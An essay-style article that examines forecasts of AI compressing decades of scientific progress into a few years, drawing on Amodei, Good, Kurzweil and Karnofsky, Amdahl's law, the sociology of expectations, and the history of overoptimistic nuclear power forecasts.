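# Claims that AI will compress decades of progress into a few years, as promise and as warning

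## What a compressed-progress claim says

A compressed-progress claim is a prediction that progress that would normally take a long time will happen in a much shorter one. Most such claims about artificial intelligence (AI) are that once AI systems can do research, decades of scientific and technological progress will happen in a few years. Company executives, philosophers, investors and governments have made these claims. Some use them to promise cures and prosperity, and others to warn that dangers will arrive before institutions can respond.

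In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, made a hopeful version of the claim. He predicted that AI would let biology and medicine make in 5 to 10 years the progress that human biologists would have made in 50 to 100. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought used the same idea as a warning. They wrote that such rapid progress would force people to make one hard-to-reverse decision after another with little time to think.

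In October 2026, the economics writer Noah Smith made both the promise and the warning on his blog, Noahpinion. He forecast a golden age of science over the next few decades, and noted in passing that it could "easily turn into a golden age of bioterrorism". Only a few years earlier, scholars were publishing papers on why ideas were getting harder to find, and the supply of able researchers looked close to fixed. Smith argues that if AI agents can work as researchers, their number depends only on chips and data centres. He adds that they don't need decades of training, can read an entire literature, and could cut the time between an experiment and a theory of it by a factor of ten or more. Much of his evidence comes from AI companies' own announcements, and he calls the results minor and preliminary. He also accepts that people may have to keep doing the long-range conceptual thinking for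 some time, though he would bet against it.

### The five parts of the claim

To check a forecast like Amodei's or Smith's, a reader has to know the baseline rate, the speed-up factor, the starting condition, the field covered, and whether the author counts discoveries or benefits that reach people.

The baseline rate is the pace that progress would keep without advanced AI, which nobody can observe. Amodei suggests judging it by what science achieved in the twentieth century and the first two decades of the twenty-first, but that may set it too high. If research was already slowing, the next century without AI would have brought less progress than the last one. Ekerdt and Wu, two economists whom Smith quotes, attribute much of the fall in American research productivity to a drop of between 37 and 53 percent in researchers' average ability as the profession grew. A slower baseline makes "the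 next hundred years of progress" easier to achieve in ten years, but it also means that those hundred years would contain less progress.

The speed-up factor is the number of baseline years divided by the number of calendar years they are compressed into. For "50 to 100 years in 5 to 10", the factor depends on how the ends of the two ranges are paired. Pairing low with low and high with high gives 50/5 = 10 and 100/10 = 10, while crossing them gives a range from 50/10 = 5 to 100/5 = 20. Amodei evidently means ten, since he derives the range from a guess that AI could raise the rate of major biological discoveries at least tenfold. But for neuroscience he writes of 100 years in 5 to 10, a slight change of wording that raises the factor from 10 to a range of 10 to 20.

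The starting condition, the event from which the years are counted, causes more errors. Amodei counts from the arrival of "powerful AI", his term for AI that surpasses Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works autonomously and runs in millions of copies. He thought in 2024 that this could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. He forecasts results five to ten years after it arrives. An arrival in 2026 would put them between 2031 and 2036, which is where his phrase "7-12 years from now" comes from, and he ties that phrase to an aggressive AI timeline. An arrival in 2045 would put them between 2050 and 2055, and his forecast about speed would be just as correct. Anyone who shortens "within ten years of powerful AI" to "within ten years" turns it into a dated prediction and adds a second forecast, about when powerful AI will exist, without arguing for it.

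The field a claim covers matters because some fields can test ideas faster than others. A mathematician can check a proof on a computer, while a biologist waits months for a result in animals. A speedup argued for in one science therefore does not carry over to another, let alone to "progress" in general.

The size of the compression depends on what the author counts, as a case described by Smith shows. OpenAI had thousands of AI agents analyze an atlas of the mouse brain that records how disrupting each gene affects different types of cell. Its researchers estimated that people doing the same analysis and reading, one gene disruption at a time, would need months to a year. The agents produced leads for understanding brain disease, which biologists still have to test by experiment. The compression is very large if the author counts analyses, but patients have not yet benefited. Amodei's tenfold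 factor likewise refers to discoveries, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, but the results he lists are benefits, such as the elimination of most cancer. To get from discoveries to benefits, he needs a further argument about clinical trials and the use of new medicines.

### Good, Kurzweil and Karnofsky

The image is much older than the present AI industry. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1962) imagined a machine with the abilities of a very gifted person. Its makers would teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and cheaper successor. There would then be an "explosive development in science", meaning one far faster than any before, and medicine would make "giant strides every month". In the next paragraph, Good warned that the elimination of disease would bring overpopulation, that efficient robots would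 bring unemployment, and that the machines would have to offer political and economic advice to make up for the problems they had caused. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

Three years later, Good (1965) introduced the term "intelligence explosion", which later literature adopted, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He argued that an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, could design better machines, and that this would lead to an intelligence explosion. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. Both of his dates have passed without one, so his claim that an explosion would follow remains untested.

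Good's best-known sentence has also been quoted without its condition. In his paper, he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that the machine is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The collection of his quotations on organism.earth ends the sentence before the proviso, which removes the warning and leaves only the promise.

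The inventor Ray Kurzweil introduced numbers to these claims. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) wrote that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress "at today's rate", and the first 100 of those would take only 25 calendar years. Both figures can be reconstructed by setting the pace in 2000 at 1 and counting each decade at the pace it reaches by its end. Ten years at 2, ten at 4 and five at 8 add up to 20 + 40 + 40 = 100, and continuing the sum to 2100 gives 20,460. This method is generous. If the pace rises smoothly through each decade, a century of progress takes about 30 years and the whole century yields about 14,800, although Kurzweil also held that the acceleration was itself speeding up.

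Kurzweil's claim differs from Amodei's in two ways. First, it has no starting condition, because it rests on a trend that Kurzweil traced back to the beginnings of life, so a delay in building some machine would not excuse a failed prediction. Second, its baseline is the pace of 2001, held constant, while Amodei's is whatever people would have achieved in the coming century. If Kurzweil were right about the trend, that would amount to some 200 centuries at the 2001 pace, and "a century of progress" would mean about 200 times as much in Amodei's claim as in Kurzweil's.

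Kurzweil's essay also records an early case of an optimist and a pessimist sharing a forecast. Event organisers often paired him with Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had argued in *Wired* magazine that people should give up certain dangerous lines of research. Kurzweil rejected this remedy but usually ended up defending Joy's premise. When a Nobel laureate on one panel objected that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years off, Kurzweil agreed that they required a hundred years of progress at the current rate, but said that this progress would take only 25 years.

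In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the argument closest to the current ones, in the *Most Important Century* series on his blog Cold Takes. He asked what would happen if AI systems could do everything that scientific and technological progress requires. Today ideas come from people, whose number grows slowly. Such AI systems could have ideas for making more and better AI systems, which would have more ideas in turn, and progress would become explosive. Karnofsky gave no speed-up factor, and he did not assume that growth would otherwise stay steady. He argued that it could not continue at its present rate for even another 10,000 years, because the galaxy does not contain enough atoms, so one should expect stagnation, explosion or collapse at some point anyway.

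Karnofsky separately estimated the odds of the starting condition, that such transformative AI would exist: more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060, and about two thirds by 2100. He declined to say whether it would be good news. The explosion might quickly lead to digital people, meaning minds that run on computers, or produce bioweapons or robot armies capable of ending humanity.

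### When AI speeds up only part of the work

Karnofsky's argument in the "most important century" series assumes that AI can do all the work. Critics led him to write about this assumption, which he thought was the argument's weakest point. In *Weak point in "most important century": full automation*, he asked what happens if AI can do only 99 percent of the work.

A formula that computer engineers know as Amdahl's law gives a first answer. Suppose that a piece of research takes one unit of time, and that AI makes a share p of it go s times faster. That share now takes p/s. The rest, 1 − p, takes as long as before. The overall speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

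overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

A ten-year project might consist of five years of reading, analysis and design, followed by five years of experiments that have to run one after the other. If AI makes the first half ten times faster, that half takes six months and the whole project takes five and a half years. With p = 0.5 and s = 10, the formula gives an overall speedup of 1/0.55, or about 1.8. Infinitely fast AI would cut the project to five years, a speedup of 2.

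However large s becomes, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − p). If p is 99 percent, Karnofsky's figure, the limit is a factor of 100, which would still be an upheaval. If p is 90 percent, the limit is 10. The tenfold compression of a whole field that Amodei forecasts therefore requires AI to accelerate more than nine tenths of the work, since exactly nine tenths would be enough only if AI did that part in no time. A large s, such as a year's reading done in a day, gives very little information about the overall speed-up. Most of the dispute is over p, which in biology depends largely on how much of the time is spent on work with cells, animals and patients.

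Smith and Amodei both get around the ceiling by relying on work done in parallel. The formula describes how long one chain of steps lasts, but a field runs many chains at once, and a hundred projects that each take five years still deliver a hundred results in five years. Smith makes this point about large numbers of agents, which can take on many questions in parallel whether or not they solve any single problem faster. This works as long as the questions are independent and there are enough laboratories, animals and volunteers for all of them. Where one discovery has to wait for another, the ceiling applies again. Amodei acknowledges this limit when he says he is very skeptical that a hundred years of progress could happen in one.

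### The sociology of expectations

The discussion so far treats the claim as a forecast that is either true or false. People also act on forecasts, and the sociology of expectations studies how they do so. It belongs to science and technology studies, the social study of how research and innovation work. Since 2002, the Expectations Network has brought together the field's economists, sociologists and students of innovation. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) described the approach as a shift from looking into the future to looking at it. They set aside, at first, whether a prediction will come true and ask how people use it now to raise resources, coordinate their work and manage uncertainty.

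The central idea is that expectations are "performative", meaning that a promise about a technology helps to bring about what it promises. It attracts investors, recruits and regulators, who take on roles and obligations towards one another and contribute money and effort. *Promises, promises, promises* (Nerlich 2017) contrasts this use of "promise" with ordinary speech, in which someone who says "I promise to feed the cat" takes on a duty. Sociologists call a description of the future a promise if it moves others to act, even if nobody has promised anything. Nerlich's example is a quarrel on Twitter over the physicist David Keith, who had written that cooling the planet by geoengineering would be cheap and technically easy. Jack Stilgoe, a scholar of science policy, called that a promise. Keith did not know what promise he was supposed to be making, and the journalist Oliver Morton pointed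 out that the passage went straight on to discuss the dangers.

Keith's position is common among people who write about AI. An author can describe a century of progress in a decade to alarm readers, and an investor can read the same page as a reason to buy. The historian Lee Vinsel calls criticism that adopts a technology's exaggerated claims "criti-hype". But the sociology of expectations does not show that such claims are exaggerated. A promise that raises money may be sound, and a field with no product yet has little else to raise money with.

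Making a promise does not make it come true, either. Brown and Michael insist on separating the effect of a prediction on people from the events it predicts, since "the past is littered with failed futures". They studied xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs in human patients. People hoped it would provide a convenient supply of donor organs, but the human body might reject tissue that was too different from its own, and tissue similar enough to be accepted might transmit animal diseases. Money could pay for more research on both problems but could not by itself remove them. The same limit applies to AI. Expectations can attract money for chips and agents, which raise s in the formula, and perhaps for laboratories, which allow more work in parallel, but they do not make a cell divide faster. A failed promise may also harm those who made it. Brown and Michael note that in clinical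 biotechnology, disappointed expectations have in some cases badly damaged the credibility of whole professions and industries.

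## Earlier promises from nuclear power, genomics and AI research

Promises of rapid progress predate AI. In 1953 and 1954, President Eisenhower and Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, described the benefits nuclear power would soon bring the public. Over the next twenty years, government agencies turned these hopes into numerical forecasts for specific dates, most of which have passed.

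### Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace"

President Dwight Eisenhower's *"Atoms for Peace" Address Before the General Assembly of the United Nations* (1953), delivered on 8 December, first describes the nuclear threat. The United States had set off 42 test explosions since 1945, its atomic bombs were more than 25 times as powerful as the first ones, and its hydrogen weapons had the explosive power of millions of tons of TNT. The Soviet Union also knew how to make nuclear weapons. Eisenhower expected that other countries, "possibly all others", would eventually share the knowledge, and warned that neither a larger arsenal nor an expensive defence could guarantee any nation's safety.

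He then described the same technology as a "great boon". Peaceful atomic power, he said, was "no dream of the future", because the capability already existed. He predicted that if the world's scientists and engineers had enough fissionable material (the uranium or plutonium whose atoms split in a bomb or a reactor), they would rapidly bring atomic power into universal and economic use, but he gave no date.

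Eisenhower proposed that governments give part of their stockpiles of nuclear material to a new International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which would guard the material and allocate it to farming, medicine and electricity for regions short of power. Material held by the agency would also no longer be available for bombs. Eisenhower conceded that the first contributions would be small, but he thought governments could make them without first agreeing on a worldwide system of inspection.

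"Already proved" was true in the narrow sense that an experimental reactor in Idaho had produced a token amount of electricity in December 1951. But Holl, Anders and Buck (1986) found in *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* that none of the American reactor projects under way at the time of the speech promised significant civilian power within the decade. Engineers had not shown that a reactor could generate electricity at a price anyone would pay.

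The speech still had large effects. American law gave the federal Atomic Energy Commission a monopoly on reactor technology, so foreign governments and private companies could not take part in what Eisenhower had described. In August 1954, after more than six months of debate, Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act that let companies own reactors. Duquesne Light, a Pittsburgh utility, offered a site and a turbine plant for the first full-scale station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, although some officials doubted it was wise to build a plant that could not produce power economically. The station reached full power in December 1957, a few months after the IAEA opened in Vienna. The promise had drawn in Congress, industry and an international agency before nuclear power was competitive, much as the sociology of expectations would predict.

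Eisenhower's government also had reasons for the promise besides cheap electricity. According to Holl and colleagues, Eisenhower wanted to break a deadlock in disarmament talks and knew that the American lead in nuclear science would not last. Gielecki and Hewlett (1994), in *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, suggest that the programme may also have been a response to the first Soviet hydrogen bomb. But the peaceful programme did not stay separate from the military one. Moriarty (2021), in *Global nuclear energy*, recalls the hope of beating swords into ploughshares and observes that some countries found ways to turn the ploughshares back into nuclear weapons.

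### "Too cheap to meter"

Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, made the most quoted promise about nuclear power on 16 September 1954, at the twentieth anniversary of the National Association of Science Writers in New York. He predicted that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". He also said they would know famine only from history books and travel safely at great speed. His prediction that they would live far longer, as disease yielded and people came to understand ageing, resembles claims in present-day essays on AI and medicine.

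Strauss expected electricity too cheap to meter within the lifetime of "our children", though a few days later he told radio interviewers that the day might be "close at hand" and that he hoped to live to see it. His speech also mentions "15 short years", but not as a deadline. In the text printed in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, a history of the phrase by the agency's historian Thomas Wellock, those words come before the forecast and refer to a list of results such as the transmutation of elements and the use of tracer atoms to study living cells. Fifteen years before the 1954 speech was 1939, about when physicists discovered fission, so he was probably describing what they had achieved since then. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Lewis Strauss*, which takes its wording from the next day's *New York Times*, puts the sentence about electricity first,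 so a reader can easily mistake the fifteen years for a deadline.

People still dispute whether Strauss meant fission, the splitting of heavy atoms that powers every commercial reactor, or fusion, the joining of light ones. At the time, he championed a secret government fusion programme called Project Sherwood. In 1980 the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body, argued that he did not name the power source because he could not mention Sherwood, citing his son, former commission staff and a biographer. Donald Hintz, chairman of the Nuclear Energy Institute, also said at a conference in 2003 that Strauss had meant fusion, and complained that the phrase had plagued the nuclear industry since its early days.

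Wellock searched Strauss's papers and found no evidence for the industry's defence that he meant fusion. The staff's suggestions for the speech concerned the reactor programme, the new law and medical isotopes, and the speech itself dealt with fission. The radio interview is stronger evidence that he meant fission. Reporters asked about commercial power from "atomic piles", an old name for fission reactors, and Strauss answered that his children and grandchildren would have power too cheap to meter. When he revealed the fusion programme in August 1955, he called fusion power a "very long range" prospect, which makes it less likely that his earlier prediction was about fusion.

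Wellock also accepts the defence that Strauss was speaking for himself. Strauss had told the science writers that a serious government body should not make predictions, but that as a person he felt free to. Neither his commission nor the power companies shared his view. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating, a utility, called the phrase "a myth", and the trade journal *Electrical World* called it a "delusion" that would make electricity bills harder to explain. Later writers who quote Strauss have mostly left out his disclaimer. Moriarty attributes the words to the chairman of the commission, and a paper from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences lists them as perhaps the most notorious of the failed energy predictions.

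The Cleveland executive objected that fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. Amdahl's law uses the same arithmetic. If fuel accounts for a fifth of the bill and the rest pays for the power station, its staff and the wires, free fuel lowers the bill by a fifth, and no further improvement in fuel can lower it more. Supporters of nuclear power were often right that the fuel would be cheap. In 1972 Clarence Larson, a member of the commission, calculated that a breeder reactor, which makes more fissionable material as it runs, would need less than 0.1 cent's worth of uranium per kilowatt-hour even if uranium rose to 500 dollars a pound. But nuclear stations are very expensive to build, and cheap uranium doesn't lower that cost.

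### Official forecasts and what utilities built

Strauss gave no quantities, but planners did, usually in gigawatts of generating capacity. One gigawatt is roughly the output of one large reactor. In 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission projected 5 gigawatts in the United States by 1970 and 40 by 1980. These figures soon looked too low. *Atomic Power Plants*, an article in the magazine Resources looking back on 1967, counted plans for 30 new plants in the first nine and a half months of that year and noted that the commission had consistently been raising its long-range projection. In March 1967 the commission doubled its figures, and orders soon exceeded those too. By the end of 1974, American utilities had 232 gigawatts in operation, under construction or on order.

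Forecasts rose as utilities ordered more reactors. According to Gielecki and Hewlett, the commission estimated in 1972 that the country would have between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. Moriarty puts the actual figure at around 95 and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences at 98, so the forecast was between eight and sixteen times too high. The Academy describes a similar forecast of 1,200 gigawatts, which it attributes to the Energy Information Administration, a government statistics office. That forecast had capacity growing by almost 700 gigawatts in the 1990s alone, a decade in which American capacity shrank slightly. To meet it, utilities would have had to finish about 70 large reactors a year, but even at the height of the boom they had ordered an average of 23 a year.

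At the invitation of the head of the IAEA, Larson looked twenty years ahead in *Atomic Energy in the United States in 1992*. He expected demand for electricity to at least triple, with nuclear power supplying about half of the electricity. He also expected breeder reactors to be making "a major penetration of the market" and the country to have permanently isolated its most radioactive waste. He correctly doubted that fusion would deliver competitive electricity before the end of the century.

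The table sets the main forecasts beside the outcomes.

| Forecast or target | Made by | Outcome | Outcome reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 825 to 1,500 gigawatts in the US by 2000 | Atomic Energy Commission, 1972 | 95 to 98 gigawatts | Moriarty; American Academy of Arts and Sciences |
| About half of US electricity by 1992 | Larson, 1972 | 21 percent in 1993 | Gielecki and Hewlett |
| High-level waste safely isolated by 1990 | Larson, 1972 | Nearly 26,000 tons of spent fuel in storage at power plants at the end of 1992 | Gielecki and Hewlett |
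| 2,500 gigawatts worldwide by 2000 | IAEA, 1976 | 348 gigawatts | Moriarty |

The IAEA published its forecast in 1976, about three years after American projections began to fall steeply. In November 1974, Project Independence, President Nixon's plan for energy self-sufficiency, also called for nuclear power to make up more than half of American generating capacity by the twenty-first century. Two months earlier, utilities had already deferred 70 of the reactors they had ordered and cancelled nine, according to a contemporary account in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. Nuclear power supplied 20 percent of the country's electricity in 2002, according to *Nuclear Power Development* (2004).

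### Why the forecasts failed

The largest error concerned demand. The *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development* reports that growth in American energy use fell from 7 percent a year to between 1 and 2 percent after the Arab oil embargo of 1973. At 7 percent a year, consumption would have multiplied by 6.6 between 1972 and 2000, but at 2 percent it would have multiplied by only 1.7, a gap in demand that no improvement in reactor design could have closed.

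Larson gave sound reasons to doubt his forecast but did not change it to reflect them. He wrote that his projection assumed that demand would keep growing as before and that no major new source of energy would appear, and that nobody could be strongly confident of either. He even listed insulation and more efficient transport as things that might add up by 1992. A few paragraphs later, he still concluded that a very substantial expansion of nuclear power appeared inevitable, partly because of the investment already made.

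Weak demand explains only part of the shortfall, because nuclear power also won a smaller share of the market than its planners expected. Supplying half of the electricity that Americans generated in 1993, instead of 21 percent, would have required about 235 gigawatts of nuclear capacity at the plants' actual rate of output. That is less than a third of the commission's lowest figure for 2000, which suggests that overestimating demand was the bigger mistake. But it is also well over twice what utilities built, and the reasons for that gap lie in the plants themselves.

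One reason was that manufacturers and utilities moved to larger reactors before they had learned enough from smaller ones. In 1967, as Holl and colleagues recount, utilities were ordering reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts when the largest plant in operation produced 255. The two newest demonstration plants, which started up that year, produced 450 and 575. Designers of the larger plants therefore had to rely on assumptions and extrapolations about safety and reliability. Early prices were also misleading. Westinghouse and General Electric had committed to selling a number of plants at fixed prices and, as Gielecki and Hewlett note, bore substantial unexpected costs in building them. These sales made nuclear power look like a viable industry, but a utility comparing a reactor with a coal plant saw a price that did not cover the cost of building the reactor. By the end of the 1960s, earlier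 estimates of the cost of nuclear plants were already proving too optimistic.

Regulation tightened in 1971. In July a court ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that the commission had to assess all environmental harm, not only radiation, before licensing a reactor. The ruling helped create a large backlog of licences. That year the commission also learned that the emergency systems meant to flood an overheating reactor core with water might not work as designed. It issued interim rules, and the hearings on them lasted a year and a half and prompted national concern about reactor safety. Supporters of nuclear power could fairly call this delay, but the questions about safety and environmental harm were real, and the industry had ordered dozens of large reactors before anyone had answered them.

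Accidents explain less of nuclear power's failure to meet its early promise than people often suppose. *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*, an article in the history magazine *Origins*, mentions protests and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, alongside technical and economic problems that the American industry never solved. The dates favour the economic explanation, at least in the United States. Utilities placed their last reactor order of the period in 1978, the year before the accident at Three Mile Island, and as of 1994 they had completed no reactor ordered after 1973. The accident did make existing plants more expensive to run, because new safety rules forced many of them to shut down for changes. American reactors were out of service 35 percent of the time on average between 1980 and 1987.

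### Preparing for the dangers

Governments prepared for some of the dangers of nuclear power before it was a large industry. Eisenhower's proposal led to the IAEA, and in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited what the industry would have to pay after a catastrophic accident. The act settled in advance who would bear the loss, but it also removed an obstacle to building reactors, so it promoted nuclear power at least as much as it addressed the danger.

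Preparation for the waste went much worse. Most reactors were built on the assumption that spent fuel would stay on site briefly and then go to a central plant that would recover the usable part. The country's only commercial plant of this kind shut down in 1972. At about the same time, after technical problems and local opposition, the Atomic Energy Commission was giving up its plan to bury high-level waste in Kansas salt mines. Holl and colleagues conclude that the commission then had no programme for disposing of this waste. Also in 1972, Larson forecast its permanent isolation within two decades. In 1982 Congress set up a procedure for choosing a burial site, and by 1994 the Department of Energy had postponed the opening from 1998 to 2003 and then to 2010.

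The commission was also poorly placed to judge the dangers, because the law required it to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. Critics saw an inherent conflict of interest. Congress accepted that argument in 1974 and divided the commission's work between a research agency and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, twenty years after the law that had opened the industry to private companies. By then the boom in reactor orders was over. This history gives only limited support to today's warnings that institutions respond too slowly to fast technology, because nuclear power developed far more slowly than forecast and the institutions were still late. Slower progress alone would not have produced a waste repository.

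### Why a list of famous failures is a biased sample

Critics of a new technology often answer a bold forecast with a list of old ones that failed. Such a list might include "too cheap to meter" and I. J. Good's guess that a machine of human ability would transform science in 1978. These examples show that confident, well-informed people can be badly wrong, but not how often, because they were chosen for having failed.

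Suppose that 50 of 100 bold forecasts come true. Writers keep quoting 20 of the failures, because they are funny or useful in an argument, but only 2 of the successes, because a forecast that came true soon reads like a plain description of the world. A reader who collects the forecasts still in circulation will find 20 failures among 22 and conclude that bold forecasts fail 91 percent of the time, when the true rate is 50 percent. An investor presentation that lists only successes has the same selection bias in the opposite direction.

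Even the history of nuclear power looks different depending on which forecasts and countries one chooses. The commission's 1962 projection was too low for the orders that followed. Larson's forecast that nuclear power would supply half the electricity failed in the United States, but Moriarty puts the share at over 70 percent in France and over 50 percent in Slovakia and Hungary. A history based on the American case would describe a disappointing technology, even though the French government carried out its plan. Energy forecasters have also missed successes. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences points out that long-term models failed to anticipate the drilling techniques that opened up shale gas and helped raise known American gas reserves by 35 percent.

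A fairer test chooses forecasts by a rule that does not depend on how they turned out. One could take every forecast that a particular agency published in a given year, or every published model of a single quantity. The Academy reproduces a similar comparison by the energy researchers Paul Craig, Ashok Gadgil and Jonathan Koomey. It covers several models from the 1970s that predicted total American energy use in 2000, and nearly all of the predictions were far too high. The model that came close was meant to show that a future powered by renewable energy was possible, not to forecast energy use. This comparison is much better evidence of over-prediction than Strauss's phrase, but the failures were not independent, because the models shared the mistaken assumption that the cheap oil and fast growth of the 1960s would continue.

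The same rule would make the record of genomics and AI research fairer. Genomics forecasts can be about the cost of reading DNA, the discovery of genes involved in disease, or treatments that reach patients, and cheaper sequencing does not guarantee new treatments. In AI, a forecast about a single task such as chess needs to be scored separately from one about machines that can do any human work. Listing only the most ambitious forecasts could make either field look hopeless, and listing only the modest ones could make it look infallible. Nobody can score a conditional forecast, such as Good's intelligence explosion, until its condition has been met.

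If someone did all this and found that only one in five forecasts of rapid progress had come true, that would be a good reason to start with low confidence in the next forecast, but it would not refute the argument for it. The nuclear record is more useful as a source of specific questions. A planner in 1972 could have asked whether electricity demand would keep compounding, what share of the bill cheap fuel could affect, and whether anyone had yet run a reactor of the size utilities were ordering. Larson did ask the first question. Forecasters can similarly ask what share of the work in a science AI can speed up, but they can't answer that from the failure of other technologies.

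Warnings are harder to score than promises because people who act on a warning are trying to stop it from coming true. Eisenhower told the General Assembly that the knowledge of how to build atomic weapons would spread, perhaps to every nation, and in the same speech asked for an agency to help prevent the worst. If fewer countries have built such weapons than he feared, he may have exaggerated the danger or the precautions may have worked, but a simple count of correct forecasts would record a failure either way.

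## Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace": a century of medicine in five to ten years

Dario Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024, partly because people took him for a pessimist. He began by explaining why Anthropic had talked so much more about AI's risks than its benefits. He wrote that market forces would bring about many of the benefits anyway, while people could still do a great deal about the risks. He also worried that AI companies sound like propagandists when they praise their own technology. But he thought people needed hope as well as fear, so he described what the world might look like "if everything goes right".

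That phrase limits the predictions to a future in which powerful AI arrives and causes no disaster. Amodei called them guesses, expected to get many details wrong, and hoped that specialists in biology, economics and international relations would write a better version. He had worked as a researcher in biology and neuroscience, and he argues the medical part most carefully.

### What powerful AI can do, and what limits it

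Powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, can do anything a person working remotely can do. It can order materials, give people instructions, operate laboratory robots and spend weeks on one task. Each copy works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, an estimate he based on how quickly the AI systems of 2024 read and wrote. Millions of copies can work separately or together, like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei repeated this definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 to specify which AI systems worried him.

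Amodei rejects two views of how fast such a country would make discoveries. The first is that it would solve every scientific problem within days. He argues that it would still have to build hardware and wait for experiments. The second is that extra intelligence would add very little, because data or society already limits progress. He finds this just as implausible, since he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very able people would solve much sooner.

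Amodei borrows an idea from economics to find an answer between the two. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, the marginal return to pilots is low, meaning that hiring another one achieves almost nothing. He proposes treating intelligence the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task and what runs short when intelligence is plentiful.

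He lists five limits. Experiments take time, because cells and animals grow at their own speed and one experiment often has to wait for the result of another. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so even enormously more computing power would let people predict them only slightly further ahead. Laws, habits and governments slow things down, and well-behaved AI would respect many of these constraints. The last limit is the laws of physics, the only one he calls absolute. He expects intelligence to find ways round many of the others over time, such as tests on cells that replace experiments on live animals.

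### From a few discoveries to a tenfold rate

The AI Amodei describes does nearly everything a biologist does, including inventing new methods and deciding which experiments to run, much as the head of a laboratory directs graduate students. Biologists who doubted that AI would transform their field often told him that it could analyse their data but not give them better data. He replies that they are picturing the wrong kind of AI.

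Amodei bases his argument for a tenfold speed-up on the history of biology, in which a very small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, arguably drive more than half of the progress. Most of these are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as genome sequencing, better microscopes, mRNA vaccines and CRISPR. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often, and most other progress in biology and medicine would follow.

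Amodei gives several reasons for thinking that talent limits the rate of discovery. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Successful projects also tended to be small and poorly funded, so money was not the main factor. Finally, he believes that many of the discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so many AI systems could pursue them at once.

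This evidence is suggestive but has other explanations. A scientist who makes one major discovery gets a better laboratory and better students, which would also lead to repeated success. The 25-year delay counts as a failure of insight only if researchers already had everything else they needed. The small, neglected projects are all successes, and Amodei does not say how many equally small projects failed.

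The tenfold figure also depends heavily on the claim that other progress follows from the major discoveries. Suppose major discoveries account for half of all progress, AI makes them ten times as frequent, and everything else continues at its old pace. Total progress would be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times as fast as before. Ten years would bring 55 years of progress, just above the bottom of his range, and five years would bring fewer than 28. To reach a factor of ten, AI must either speed up the other half as well or make major discoveries more than ten times as frequent. Amodei allows for both, since he expects AI to do most of biologists' work and gives ten as a minimum.

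### Why 1,000 years in ten, but not 100 in one

Amodei writes that he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, though it may sound absurd, but very skeptical of 100 years in one. He doubts the short timescale rather than the size of the speed-up, since 1,000 years in ten and 100 years in one are both hundredfold. He thinks that some work takes a minimum time however much intelligence is available.

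Running more projects in parallel multiplies the results but does not shorten a series of experiments in which each depends on the one before. This is why Amodei can accept a very large amount of progress in a decade and still reject a much smaller amount in a year. But achieving 1,000 years of biology in ten would also require most of those discoveries to be independent of each other, and his evidence for that comes from a few decades.

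Clinical trials are the obvious example of a process with a minimum time. Amodei blames their slowness partly on bureaucracy but more on weak drugs. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to show that it helps. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many. He therefore expects much better drugs to get through trials much faster. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. If a drug takes about a year from start to finish and needs only "a few tries", several rounds fit within 5 to 10 years.

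He also expects the new treatments to reach patients. He observes that people generally use new medicines once they exist, even though societies have held back some other technologies that work, such as nuclear power and supersonic flight.

### The predictions and their hedges

Amodei calls the result the "compressed 21st century". He says he used no rigorous methodology to list what it might contain. The table gives his main predictions, all for the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives, with the reservation he attached to each.

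| Subject | Prediction | Amodei's reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Fast-evolving strains in hospitals may persist, and worldwide eradication depends on poverty and inequality |
| Cancer | Cuts of 95 percent or more in both deaths and new cases "seem possible" | Probably the hardest disease to destroy fully, and some rare cancers may remain |
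| Genetic disease | Embryo screening prevents most of it, and a successor to CRISPR may cure most existing cases | Diseases that affect a large share of the body's cells may hold out longest |
| Alzheimer's | Prevention, perhaps by fairly simple means | Doctors may find existing damage very hard to reverse |
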